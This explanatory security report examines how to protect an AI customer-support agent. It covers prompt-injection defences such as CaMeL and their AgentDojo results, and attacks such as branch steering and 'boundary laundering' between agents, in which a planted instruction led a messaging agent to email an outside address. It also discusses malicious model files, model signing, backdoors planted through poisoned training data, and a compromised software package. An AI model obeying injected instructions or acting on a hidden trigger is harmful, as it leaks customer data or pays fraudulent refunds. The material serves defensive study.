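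To follow the rule, Microsoft would have had to choose which Copilot function to restrict. If Copilot ignored all outside email when answering questions about internal work, it could not compare a client's latest request with the contract. If its answers loaded nothing from other sites, they would lack some images and previews, which seems a much smaller loss.

### What the rule would cost the support agent

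The support agent has all three properties. It reads messages from strangers, looks up customers' orders, and can send replies and pay refunds. The company could keep strangers' words away from the model by replacing free text with a form where customers choose an order and a reason. That would be safer, but a conventional program could process the form, and the shops are paying for an agent that understands emails.

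Without the private data, the agent could explain the returns policy but couldn't say where a parcel is. It would also have to lose access to the payment service, which is a sensitive system under Meta's definition.

The remaining option is for the agent to prepare replies and refunds for a person to approve. Imagine a shop with 400 tickets a day, 80 of which lead to a refund. At one minute per reply and two minutes per refund, the checks would take 560 minutes of staff time a day, or more than nine hours. The shop would still save the time spent writing replies, but it could no longer leave the agent to work overnight.

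The company can reduce this burden by limiting each session to one ticket and one customer. Software outside the model would identify the customer, open only that person's orders and send the reply only to the address on file. An injected instruction could then not make the agent send one customer's details to another, because the session would contain only one customer's data. This departs somewhat from the rule, since the agent would still communicate externally without approval, but an attacker could steal much less. Replies would also have to exclude automatically loaded content, which EchoLeak used to send data out.

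Refunds still need a check, because the person who wrote the malicious message may be the customer who receives the money. Meta warns that people sometimes confirm requests blindly, and someone approving 80 refunds a day might well start to. It would help if the approval screen took the order and delivery status directly from the shop's records, because a successful injection could also mislead an approver who saw only the agent's summary. If the shop exempted refunds below, say, 20 euros, an attacker could send a hundred tickets asking for 19 euros each.

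## CaMeL and the testing of defences against prompt injection

If ordinary software restricts a session to one customer's orders, the restriction holds no matter how badly an email misleads the model. Many other defences against prompt injection try to stop the email from misleading the model. Preventing this would be better, because a model that reliably ignored strangers' instructions could keep all its tools, but nobody has yet shown how to guarantee it.

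### Training, filters and system design

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) groups the defences by whether they act inside the model, on the text it receives, or in the software around it.

A developer can train a model to put the operator's instructions ahead of anything it finds in an email or on a web page. Operators get this protection without any work, and it may cover wordings that nobody anticipated. But training only makes the model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions. Nobody can inspect a trained model and establish that no malicious email will ever succeed, and a company that rents its model usually can't retrain it after an attack succeeds.

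Filters act on the text that enters or leaves the model. An input filter may be a classifier, like the one in Copilot, or a program that deletes suspicious instructions before the model sees them. Operators can also mark untrusted passages (spotlighting) or repeat the real task after them. An output filter checks the model's answers and tool calls for things like card numbers or links to unknown sites, so it can catch a leak even if the input filter missed the instruction that caused it.

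Filters can reduce the number of successful attacks, but they can't guarantee to stop them all. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword an attack endlessly. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cites a study in which disguised text got past widely used filters in up to 100 percent of cases. Stricter filters also block more legitimate messages, such as a customer writing "please ignore my last message".

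Designers of system-level defences assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, so they limit what can happen next. If the support agent has no tool for exporting the customer list, no email can make it export the list. This guarantee covers only the actions that the designer thought to restrict, and it fails if the software that enforces it has a flaw.

Suppliers often combine several defences. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses carefully written operator instructions, spotlighting, the detection product Prompt Shields, and FIDES, a system design that controls where information may flow.

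### A refund request under CaMeL

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published a system design named CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The design builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models and keep untrusted text away from the one that controls the tools.

In CaMeL, the privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short program to carry out the request. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A conventional software interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks every tool call against the operator's policies before making it.

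CaMeL trusts the user's request completely, so our support company has to decide who counts as the user. If it gave the customer's message to the privileged model as the request, an attacker could simply dictate the program. The request therefore has to come from the shop, perhaps as a standing instruction to deal with each new ticket under the refund policy. A ticket about a broken lamp, order 4417, might then go through these steps:

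1. The privileged model reads the shop's instruction, the refund policy and the tool descriptions, but not the ticket. Its program says to fetch the ticket, extract the order number and the reason, look up the order, refund the price if the goods arrived damaged within the last 30 days, and send a confirmation.
2. The interpreter fetches the ticket and labels its text as coming from an outsider.
3. The quarantined model reads the ticket and returns "4417" and "damaged". Both values keep the outsider label.
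4. The interpreter looks up order 4417 in the shop's database and gets a price of 60 euros. It also records that this lookup depended on a number from the ticket.
5. Before paying, the interpreter applies the shop's policy for refunds. The order must belong to the customer who sent the ticket, the amount must not exceed the price, and the money must go back to the card that paid.

Suppose the ticket also contains an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger. The quarantined model may well follow it, but it has no way to send an email, and the program contains no step that touches the customer list. The attacker would have to work within the existing steps, for example by getting the quarantined model to return another customer's order number. The program includes a refund, so the plan alone would not prevent a refund on that order. The policy in step 5 would block it because the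 order belongs to someone else.

The attacker can still influence which branch of the program runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. Their definition of security does not count it as a breach, because the trusted plan already contained both branches. In the refund example, the word "damaged" leads to a payment, while "changed my mind" might not. A customer who lies about a lamp gets the same result without any prompt injection, so CaMeL does not prevent ordinary refund fraud.

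The policies take some care to write. A rule that refused every tool call containing data from outsiders would stop all refunds here, because the order number comes from the customer, but accepting any valid order number would let the attacker choose whose order to refund. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that a large organisation may need such rules for hundreds of tools, and that the rules could become inconsistent or duplicate one another. They suggest allowing harmless reads after a basic check and requiring strong approval for irreversible actions.

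### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers commonly test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that another group led by Debenedetti released in 2024. It simulates an office, a bank, a workplace chat service and a travel service. Testers give an agent 97 ordinary tasks, such as sending two people feedback on their websites, and plant instructions, covering 35 attacker goals, in the material it reads. They measure the share of tasks the agent completes and the share of attacks that succeed.

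*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues give more detailed figures, though their co-author Ilia Shumailov also co-wrote the CaMeL paper. They adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent passes work to several specialised agents, and ran 949 attacks against each of five models in each configuration. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, compared with 0.2 percent when every agent used it.

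The benefit varied a lot between models. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 36.1 to 0.5 percent with GPT-4.1 and from 24.6 to 0.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without it. The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies because they considered any particular set arbitrary. Their results therefore show the effect of separating the plan from the data, but not of checks like the one in step 5.

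Those checks can stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. CaMeL completed 37.5 percent of the tasks with its policies on. Turning them off roughly doubled that rate but let some attacks succeed. The three researchers were promoting a rival system, and a different set of policies might have blocked fewer legitimate payments. Still, banking is the part of AgentDojo closest to our refund agent, and a shop would be unlikely to pay for software that completed so few tasks.

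Estimates of the overall loss in task completion differ. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67 percent of tasks across all of AgentDojo, but they cite a different paper for this figure, so it deserves some caution. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, again without policies. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

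Most of these failures occurred because the privileged model has to commit to a program before the data is read, and sometimes the data shows that another step is needed. If a ticket includes a question about a second order, an ordinary agent can look that order up, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already allowed for it. This is a serious drawback for customer support, where people write about several things at once. The company could reduce the problem by preparing programs for the most common kinds of ticket and sending the rest to staff.

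CaMeL is also slower than an ordinary agent. *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes another rival design, attributes substantial overhead to writing the program, rewriting it after errors, and making extra calls to the quarantined model. Tallam and Miller estimate that reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds, based on response times for the older GPT-4. They report that reusing known-safe programs and replacing some model calls with conventional code cut the time and computing cost by up to half in their company's internal tests. A ten-second delay would matter in a live chat but hardly for a support email.

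### What CaMeL does not cover

CaMeL protects an agent's actions better than its answers. Tallam and Miller note that it does not inspect the final text an agent shows a person. If a document contains a false request to forward a file, the agent's summary might repeat the request and the reader might act on it. In EchoLeak, a related case, data left Copilot when a program displayed an answer. CaMeL could have missed that route too unless its designers had treated displaying an answer as a tool call with its own policy.

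Some leaks bypass the policies. If a program repeats a harmless web request once for every unit in a private number, whoever receives the requests can learn the number by counting them. Errors and delays can similarly reveal private data. Tallam and Miller propose capping such loops and making successful and failed steps look alike from outside, but these measures add work and may slow the agent further.

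Garby and colleagues also found flaws in how the interpreter tracks data, which can lead it to label a value as trusted even though untrusted text determined it. For example, a program might treat a refund as needing no approval by default and change this only if the quarantined model reports something odd. If a malicious ticket causes the model to report nothing, the default stays in place and keeps its trusted label, although the attacker in effect chose it. Better software could fix this fault, but it shows that a theoretical guarantee depends on the program that implements it.

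The most practical gap appears when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The agent that read the database and the one that coordinated the work both kept to their programs. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which handled messaging. That agent treated the coordinator as its trusted user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction in the summary and added an email to an outside address.

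They call this boundary laundering, and they prove that any system of two or more such agents is vulnerable to it if the agents can freely pass on results from an untrusted source. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In their tests, this stopped the last successful attacks but lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points. Our support company would face the same problem if it split its product into one agent that reads tickets and another that pays refunds.

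### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Boundary laundering also exposes a weakness in the benchmark. Attacks on the individually protected agents succeeded only 0.2 percent of the time, but researchers who understood the design could build an attack that went through the gap between agents. A low attack success rate may mean that a defence is strong, or only that few of the test attacks targeted its weak point.

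Tests with fixed attacks also overstate protection because developers can train models and tune filters on a public benchmark's attacks, or on similar ones, while a real attacker who fails can study the defence, change the wording and try again. GPT-5.5, for example, resisted all 949 attacks in the adapted AgentDojo, but in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against it 20.8 percent of the time when allowed 15 attempts. The two tests differ in more than the choice of attacks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of adaptation alone. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against treating the absence of successful attacks in AgentDojo as evidence of general robustness.

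Zhan and colleagues reported in *Adaptive attacks break defenses against indirect prompt injection attacks on LLM agents* (2025) that attacks tailored to published defences could defeat them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), including co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes, opened the testing to the public in a large competition. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, every frontier model in the competition was vulnerable to at least some attacks.

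Adaptive tests are harder to compare because their results depend on the attackers' skill, time and knowledge of the defence. Even the same test may give a different result when repeated, so Srivastava and colleagues recommend running it several times. They also recommend using attacks that fit the product, since a support agent that refuses to discuss weapons may still issue a fraudulent refund. A buyer of that agent would want to know how often attackers obtained money or another customer's data, and whether the testers could adapt after each failure.

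### Attack success rates in 2026

Developers publish some of these results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. A spring 2026 comparison by VentureBeat found large differences in what they disclosed. Anthropic reported results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and showed how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI published a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used AgentDojo.

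The table gives results from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, and Claude Opus 5, published in July. The Opus 5 card also compares Anthropic's models with competitors on Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection. The figures are secondhand, from VentureBeat; Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*; and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

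| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| The same test, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| The same test, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
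| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | Schneier |
| Meta's Muse Spark, Gray Swan | 15 | 16.5% | Schneier |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5, browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

The same model can be safe from prompt injection in one setting and vulnerable in another, as Opus 4.6 was. A supplier that quotes its model developer's best test result may therefore be describing a product very different from its own. The supplier's product may also lack the filters that the developer puts around its own products.

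Models seem to be improving quickly. The attack success rate after 15 attempts was little more than a third as high for Opus 5 as for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, says that the newer model did similarly or better on every prompt injection test reported. It also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

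If the 129 scenarios in the browser test were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, the result of zero would still be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a weakness in up to about 2.3 percent of those situations, and real attackers don't choose situations at random.

### A small rate over many attempts

PYMNTS reports a 1 percent attack success rate from Anthropic's tests against an adaptive attacker that combined several known techniques. The article describes the figure as meaningful risk rather than a solved problem, and a short calculation shows why. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, it has a 99 percent chance of failure. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 percent. The attacker therefore has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success:

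1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

The chance of at least one success passes one half at the 69th attempt. Someone who sent our support agent 20 malicious tickets a day would make that attempt on the fourth day.

Attempts are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the next, which is rarely quite true. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that 2025 model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38 percent for ten, which is close to the reported figure, and 99 percent for 100, which is far too high.

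One likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose each attack has a 2 percent chance of working on half of the tickets and no chance on the other half, which gives the average of 1 percent. After 100 attempts on the same kind of ticket, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 87 percent for the first kind and zero for the second, so the average is about 43 percent instead of 63. Repeating an attack that has already failed may also achieve little.

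An attacker may learn from each failure and improve the next attempt, but the operator can learn from those failures too. David C advises companies to log tool calls and respond to failed ones, because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack. In CaMeL, a series of refund requests blocked by the policy would be a useful warning if someone was watching for it.

### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

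David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, thinks it is very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Programmers can fully stop SQL injection, the equivalent attack on databases, by keeping commands separate from data, but a language model does not separate the two. He sees training, detection and marking as attempts to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it.

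According to The Decoder, OpenAI also acknowledged in December that the problem may never be fully solved. The Opus 5 results came after both statements and give some reason to hope that successful attacks could become rare. They don't contradict David C's argument, which is about what anyone can guarantee. He tells buyers to be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce the risk.

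His main advice is to limit the agent's actions with software that doesn't depend on a language model, and he cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on the approach. He also recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, a shop would let a customer look at their own order and ask for a refund, but not approve the refund or open the customer list, so an agent reading the customer's email should be able to do no more than the customer can.

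David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. Whether the risk is tolerable for our support agent depends on how much harm one successful attack could do. If the agent can pay at most 19 euros without a person's approval, 100 attacks with a 1 percent chance of success each would cost the shop about 19 euros on average, which it might accept as it accepts some shoplifting. If the same agent can export the customer list, a single successful attack could expose every customer.

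## Malicious model files on Hugging Face, and model signing

An input filter that protects our support agent from malicious emails may itself be a model, which the company could download for free from Hugging Face. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, hosted 2.7 million of them in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). Anyone can open an account there and publish a model. The company has to check whether the file is safe to open, as well as how well the filter works, because some model formats let the publisher run code on the computer that loads the file.

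### Why loading a model can run a program

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which a program saves to a file and later loads. Most developers work in Python, a programming language whose built-in tool for saving objects is called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python carries them out as it loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that these instructions can import almost any Python function and call it with arguments stored in the file. A legitimate file calls functions that rebuild tables of weights, but a malicious one can call a function that runs operating system commands, and the damage may be done before the filter has read any email. People have publicised this danger since 2011.

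Hugging Face introduced a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. According to *CryptoTensors* (2025), a safetensors file consists of a header that describes the data, followed by the raw numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and doesn't execute any instructions from the file. Unlike pickle, safetensors can't rebuild arbitrary Python objects, but few models need that.

PyTorch, the main software for building models, has used a restricted loader by default since version 2.6. The loader still reads pickle files but refuses any function outside a short list. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories (folders in which publishers keep models) that offered only pickle files, and found that the loader would refuse at least one file in 219 of them, or 15.4 percent. Some software libraries switch the loader off to keep their models working, and a developer who follows their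 instructions may lose the protection without noticing.

Safetensors protects only the loading of the weights. A repository may also contain Python code for an unusual model design, and Hugging Face's Transformers library will run that code if the user sets an option to trust it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) points out that the danger extends to any format that mixes data with executable logic, such as Keras models with "Lambda layers", which can contain custom code.

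### How much use still depends on pickle

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9 percent of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found them in 9.3 percent of 10,023 popular repositories. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because *DITTO* covers only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier figure covers repositories of every age. Developers keep downloading old models for years, and publishers who switch to safetensors often leave the pickle copy in place. Most publishers of popular new models seem to have stopped using pickle files, but many older ones remain in use.

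The remaining 9.3 percent includes files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month, so a well-known publisher doesn't guarantee a safe format. Still, the support company could refuse pickle files, since more than nine in ten of the popular new repositories contain none.

### Malicious models found on the hub

Researchers had found malicious pickle models on Hugging Face before 2025. Some collected details about the victim's computer, some stole credentials, and some opened a connection through which the attacker could type commands. JFrog, which sells software that scans for such files, reports in its *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) that its researchers identified 495 models with working attacks of this sort. That is fewer than one in 5,000 of the 2.7 million models on the hub in April, though the true number could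 be higher because researchers may have missed some.

A malware attack on Hugging Face users in May 2026 did not need a malicious model file. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security firm HiddenLayer, describes a repository that impersonated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its documentation almost word for word. The attackers told users to run an accompanying script, which on Windows computers downloaded a program that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Hugging Face removed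 the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

A company that accepted only safetensors files would still have been at risk if an employee had run the script. The attackers relied on people misidentifying the publisher, as attackers have long done with ordinary software.

### What scanners flag and what they miss

Hugging Face checks uploaded files with several scanners, including one from the security firm Protect AI, and displays the results. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, by 1 April 2025 the firm had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Protect AI flags the ability to run arbitrary code whatever the author's intention, so this total is far from a count of attacks. It does this because attackers can make a harmful file look innocent. The policy is defensible, but a developer who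 sees the same warning on thousands of ordinary models will probably stop reading it.

JFrog examined the models that Hugging Face marked "unsafe" after pickle scanning and judged more than 96 percent of them harmless. JFrog was promoting a rival scanner, so it had a reason to look for false alarms, but Qin's team later found the same problem. Among 8,859 pickle files with a scan result, Hugging Face had marked 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used a common Python function, also useful to attackers, that looks up part of an object by its name. The 21 files are a small sample, and they came from popular repositories, where a malicious file is probably least likely to survive for long.

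Scanners also miss attacks. JFrog found a model labeled "safe" that, when loaded, downloaded and opened a second, malicious one. Qin and colleagues gave three scanners seven files, taken from earlier research, whose packaging hid the dangerous part. None of the scanners could read any of them. A company can at least protect itself against this failure by rejecting every file its scanner can't read.

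False alarms matter more when real attacks are rare. In Qin's tests, PickleScan, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 697 harmless files, or about 25 percent. If one file in 5,000 were malicious and PickleScan always caught it, scanning 5,000 files would produce around 1,270 false alarms and one correct alert. The team's own scanner, DITTO, wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of harmless files on their benchmark, which would mean about 35 false alarms in the same 5,000 files.

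DITTO traces what a file would do without letting it do anything dangerous, then uses a language model to judge whether those steps make sense for loading a model. It caught all 92 malicious files in the benchmark. But the language model's input includes material from the attacker, so a malicious file might contain a prompt injection meant to get the file classified as safe.

The support company needs perhaps three downloaded models, so an engineer can look into every warning. Developers probably don't usually do this. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched open-source projects for 16,977 models flagged in Protect AI's database and found 3,757 of them, or 22.1 percent, in at least one project. "Vulnerable" is a rather strong word, because many of the flagged models are presumably harmless, and a project that mentions a model may load a safetensors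 copy of it. More worrying, the recurring code patterns they extracted showed no sign of anyone checking a model's source or contents, so code like that would load a malicious model as readily as a safe one.

### Checking a downloaded model

The support company has found a classifier it likes. The company can reduce the risk in seven steps, and an auditor could examine the records of each step.

1. Choose a publisher. It is safer to start from the publisher's own website and follow the link to Hugging Face than to search the hub by name, where an impostor may come first. Download counts are poor evidence, as the May 2026 case showed.

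2. Pin an exact version. A publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's account, can change a repository after the company has approved it. Hugging Face gives each saved revision its own identifier. Software that requests this revision, and not simply the latest one, won't pick up later changes. It won't pick up corrections either, so someone has to review new revisions from time to time.

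3. Check a hash. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing a single weight produces a different code. The company records the hash when it approves the file, and its servers recompute it before loading. A match means that the file is the one the company approved. If the company instead copies the expected hash from the download page, an attacker who controls the page can replace both the file and the hash.

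4. Verify the publisher's signature, if there is one. This shows who vouched for the files before the company first saw them.

5. Scan the file, preferably with more than one scanner. An engineer should investigate warnings before anyone loads the file, and record why the company accepted it if the warning turned out to be false.

6. Load the model in isolation. The first load should happen in a sandbox, an environment that technically restricts what a program can reach, with no network access, credentials or customer data. Hidden code might still run there, but it would have little to steal and no easy way to send it out. If the model comes only as a pickle file, an engineer can often load it in the sandbox, save the weights as safetensors and let only the new file into the product.

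7. Record the model in an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. The entry should give the publisher, the exact revision, the hash, the known training data and the products that use the model.

Step 7 can use CycloneDX, a common format for listing software components, including models and datasets. It has been adopted as the international standard ECMA-424, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). Like a record of model lineage, the list is useful when something goes wrong. If a researcher announces that a particular model revision is malicious, the company can find out within minutes which of its products use it.

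Few of these steps take much work. An engineer can set up steps 2 and 3 in an afternoon, and they then run automatically. But SOC 2's CC6.8 and ISO 27001's supplier controls don't mention any of the steps, so a company could pass an audit without doing them.

### How a publisher signs a model

Hashes show whether files match a list, but not who wrote the list. The publisher can show that with a digital signature. It keeps a private key secret and shares the matching public key with anyone who wants it. A program uses the private key to compute a signature for the list, and anyone with the public key can check that signature. Forging a signature without the private key isn't feasible.

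The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard way to sign models. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer described it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), published that June, two months after the first full release of the accompanying software. A large model may consist of dozens of weight files, plus configuration files and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads. The signing program computes a hash for each file, lists the hashes in a file called a manifest, and signs the manifest. It stores the result separately, so the model doesn't change.

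To verify the model, a user's software first checks the signature on the manifest and then recomputes the hash of every file, according to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*. If an attacker alters one configuration file, its hash no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker also updates the manifest to match, the signature check fails.

A signature is only useful if the user knows whose key made it. The publisher can use a plain key pair, or a certificate in which an authority vouches that the key belongs to, for example, NVIDIA. Both require the publisher to guard a private key for years. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* describes an alternative from the open-source project Sigstore, applied to files that describe AI agents. The publisher's build system proves its identity with a login it already has, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties a temporary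 key to that identity. The build system signs the file and discards the key, so nobody can steal it later. It then records the signature in a public log that allows additions but no changes.

With any of these methods, the user has to specify the expected identity in advance. The impostor of May 2026 could have validly signed its repository under its own name and passed a check that accepted any valid signature. Checking for OpenAI's signature would have caught it, but this works only if OpenAI signs the real release and the user knows which identity it signs with.

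The manifest also has to list every file that affects the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested the common practice of signing only the weights. This leaves the metadata files open to tampering, along with the templates that arrange instructions and messages into the text the model receives. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs prevents that attack, but according to the paper, this is rare on open model hubs.

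Many people run quantised models, whose weights have been rounded to save memory. Rounding changes the files, so the original publisher's signature no longer covers them. Whoever did the rounding can sign the new files, but then the user has to trust that person as well.

### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in the NGC Catalog, its own download site, according to its *Model Signature Verification*. NVIDIA is the clearest example of a large publisher that routinely signs its models. Its software for running models automatically checks downloaded files against known hashes, but customers have to verify the signatures separately.

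Signature checking lags behind signing elsewhere too. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found in July that enforcement was still manual on the servers that download and run models. It mentions an add-on for Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many servers. The add-on can automatically verify a model's signature before the software that uses the model starts. Red Hat includes a version in one of its products.

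A supplier's statement that it uses signed models doesn't show that anyone verifies the signatures. In a survey JFrog commissioned of 1,508 security, development and operations professionals, 97 percent claimed certified model governance, yet 48 percent said they would need a week or more to produce proof for an audit. An auditor could check for signature verification more quickly by changing one byte in a test copy of the model and seeing whether the server still loads it.

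### Origin, integrity and behaviour

A valid signature is evidence that a particular publisher signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. It is not evidence of how the model will respond to inputs. If someone corrupted the training data, the publisher will unknowingly sign a corrupted model, and every check on the signature will succeed.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current methods have no efficient way to tie signed records of the training data cryptographically to the finished model. Even if they did, the records would show which documents went into the training, and somebody would still have to find the bad ones among millions.

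An attacker may need very few documents to poison a model. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. At 0.1 percent, for instance, an attacker would have to poison 260,000 documents in a training set of 260 million.

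The team trained models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training sets grew with the models, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers added a fixed number of poisoned documents to each training set to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size. At 1,000 tokens per document, the largest training set would hold 260 million documents, of which about one in a million would be poisoned.

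In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues also varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data and how the poisoned documents were spread through training. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task, which is closer to what the support company might do itself. If it fine-tuned a model on 100,000 old tickets, anyone who had written to the shops could have contributed to the training data, and the number of tickets would offer less protection than it seems to.

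The pattern might not hold for the leading commercial models, which are much larger than the study's 13-billion-parameter model. Gibberish is also easy to plant and easy to notice. An attacker who wanted the support agent to approve refunds on hearing a secret phrase would need the model to make the right tool call in response to the phrase and otherwise work normally. The attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters, and the backdoor would have to survive any later training. The result is a reason not to rely on the size of the training set for protection, but it doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a commercial model.

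A buyer can get direct evidence of a model's behaviour only by testing it, and the tests will miss a backdoor unless an input happens to contain the phrase that triggers it.

### A model behind an API

The support company's main model runs on the developer's servers, and the company reaches it through an API. Because the company never loads the model file, code hidden in the file can't run on the company's computers. But the company also can't hash the file, verify a signature on it or scan it.

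The company is left with weaker evidence of the model's origin and integrity. The encrypted connection confirms that the company has reached the provider's server, but not which model produced the answer. To check integrity, the company can request a fixed version by name, if the provider offers one, and log the version name returned with each answer, but it has to take the provider's word that the name still refers to the same weights. It can also ask whether the provider signs its models internally and verifies them before they run. The model's entry in the AI bill of materials will have a provider, a version name and dates, but no hash.

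The model's behaviour is the only thing the company can check for itself. It could send the model the same 300 test tickets every night and compare the model's decisions with the correct ones. A model that normally gets 5 percent wrong would make about 15 errors a night, with some variation. Thirty errors would be very unlikely by chance and a good reason to call the provider. This test can reveal an unannounced change of model or a fault in the company's own instructions.

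If a model has a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, the company has to rely on the limits outside the model that it already needs for prompt injection. These limits work whether an incoming email or a document in the training data misled the model.

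## The compromised LiteLLM package of March 2026

To send requests to a model's API, the support company might well use LiteLLM, an open-source Python library from the start-up BerriAI. LiteLLM lets developers call more than 100 models in the same way and switch providers without rewriting their product. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the computers they ran on. They did this by tampering with an ordinary software package and didn't have to manipulate a model. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 auditors have known about this kind of risk for years, and LiteLLM advertised compliance with both standards.

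### How the attackers got permission to publish

The attack started with Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known vulnerabilities in software. LiteLLM ran Trivy in the automated process that builds and publishes its releases. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua disclosed on 1 March that it had been breached, then changed its credentials without revoking all the old ones at once. Aqua said the change took a few days, during which an intruder with a working credential could have copied the new ones. On 19 March, attackers published malicious versions of Trivy.

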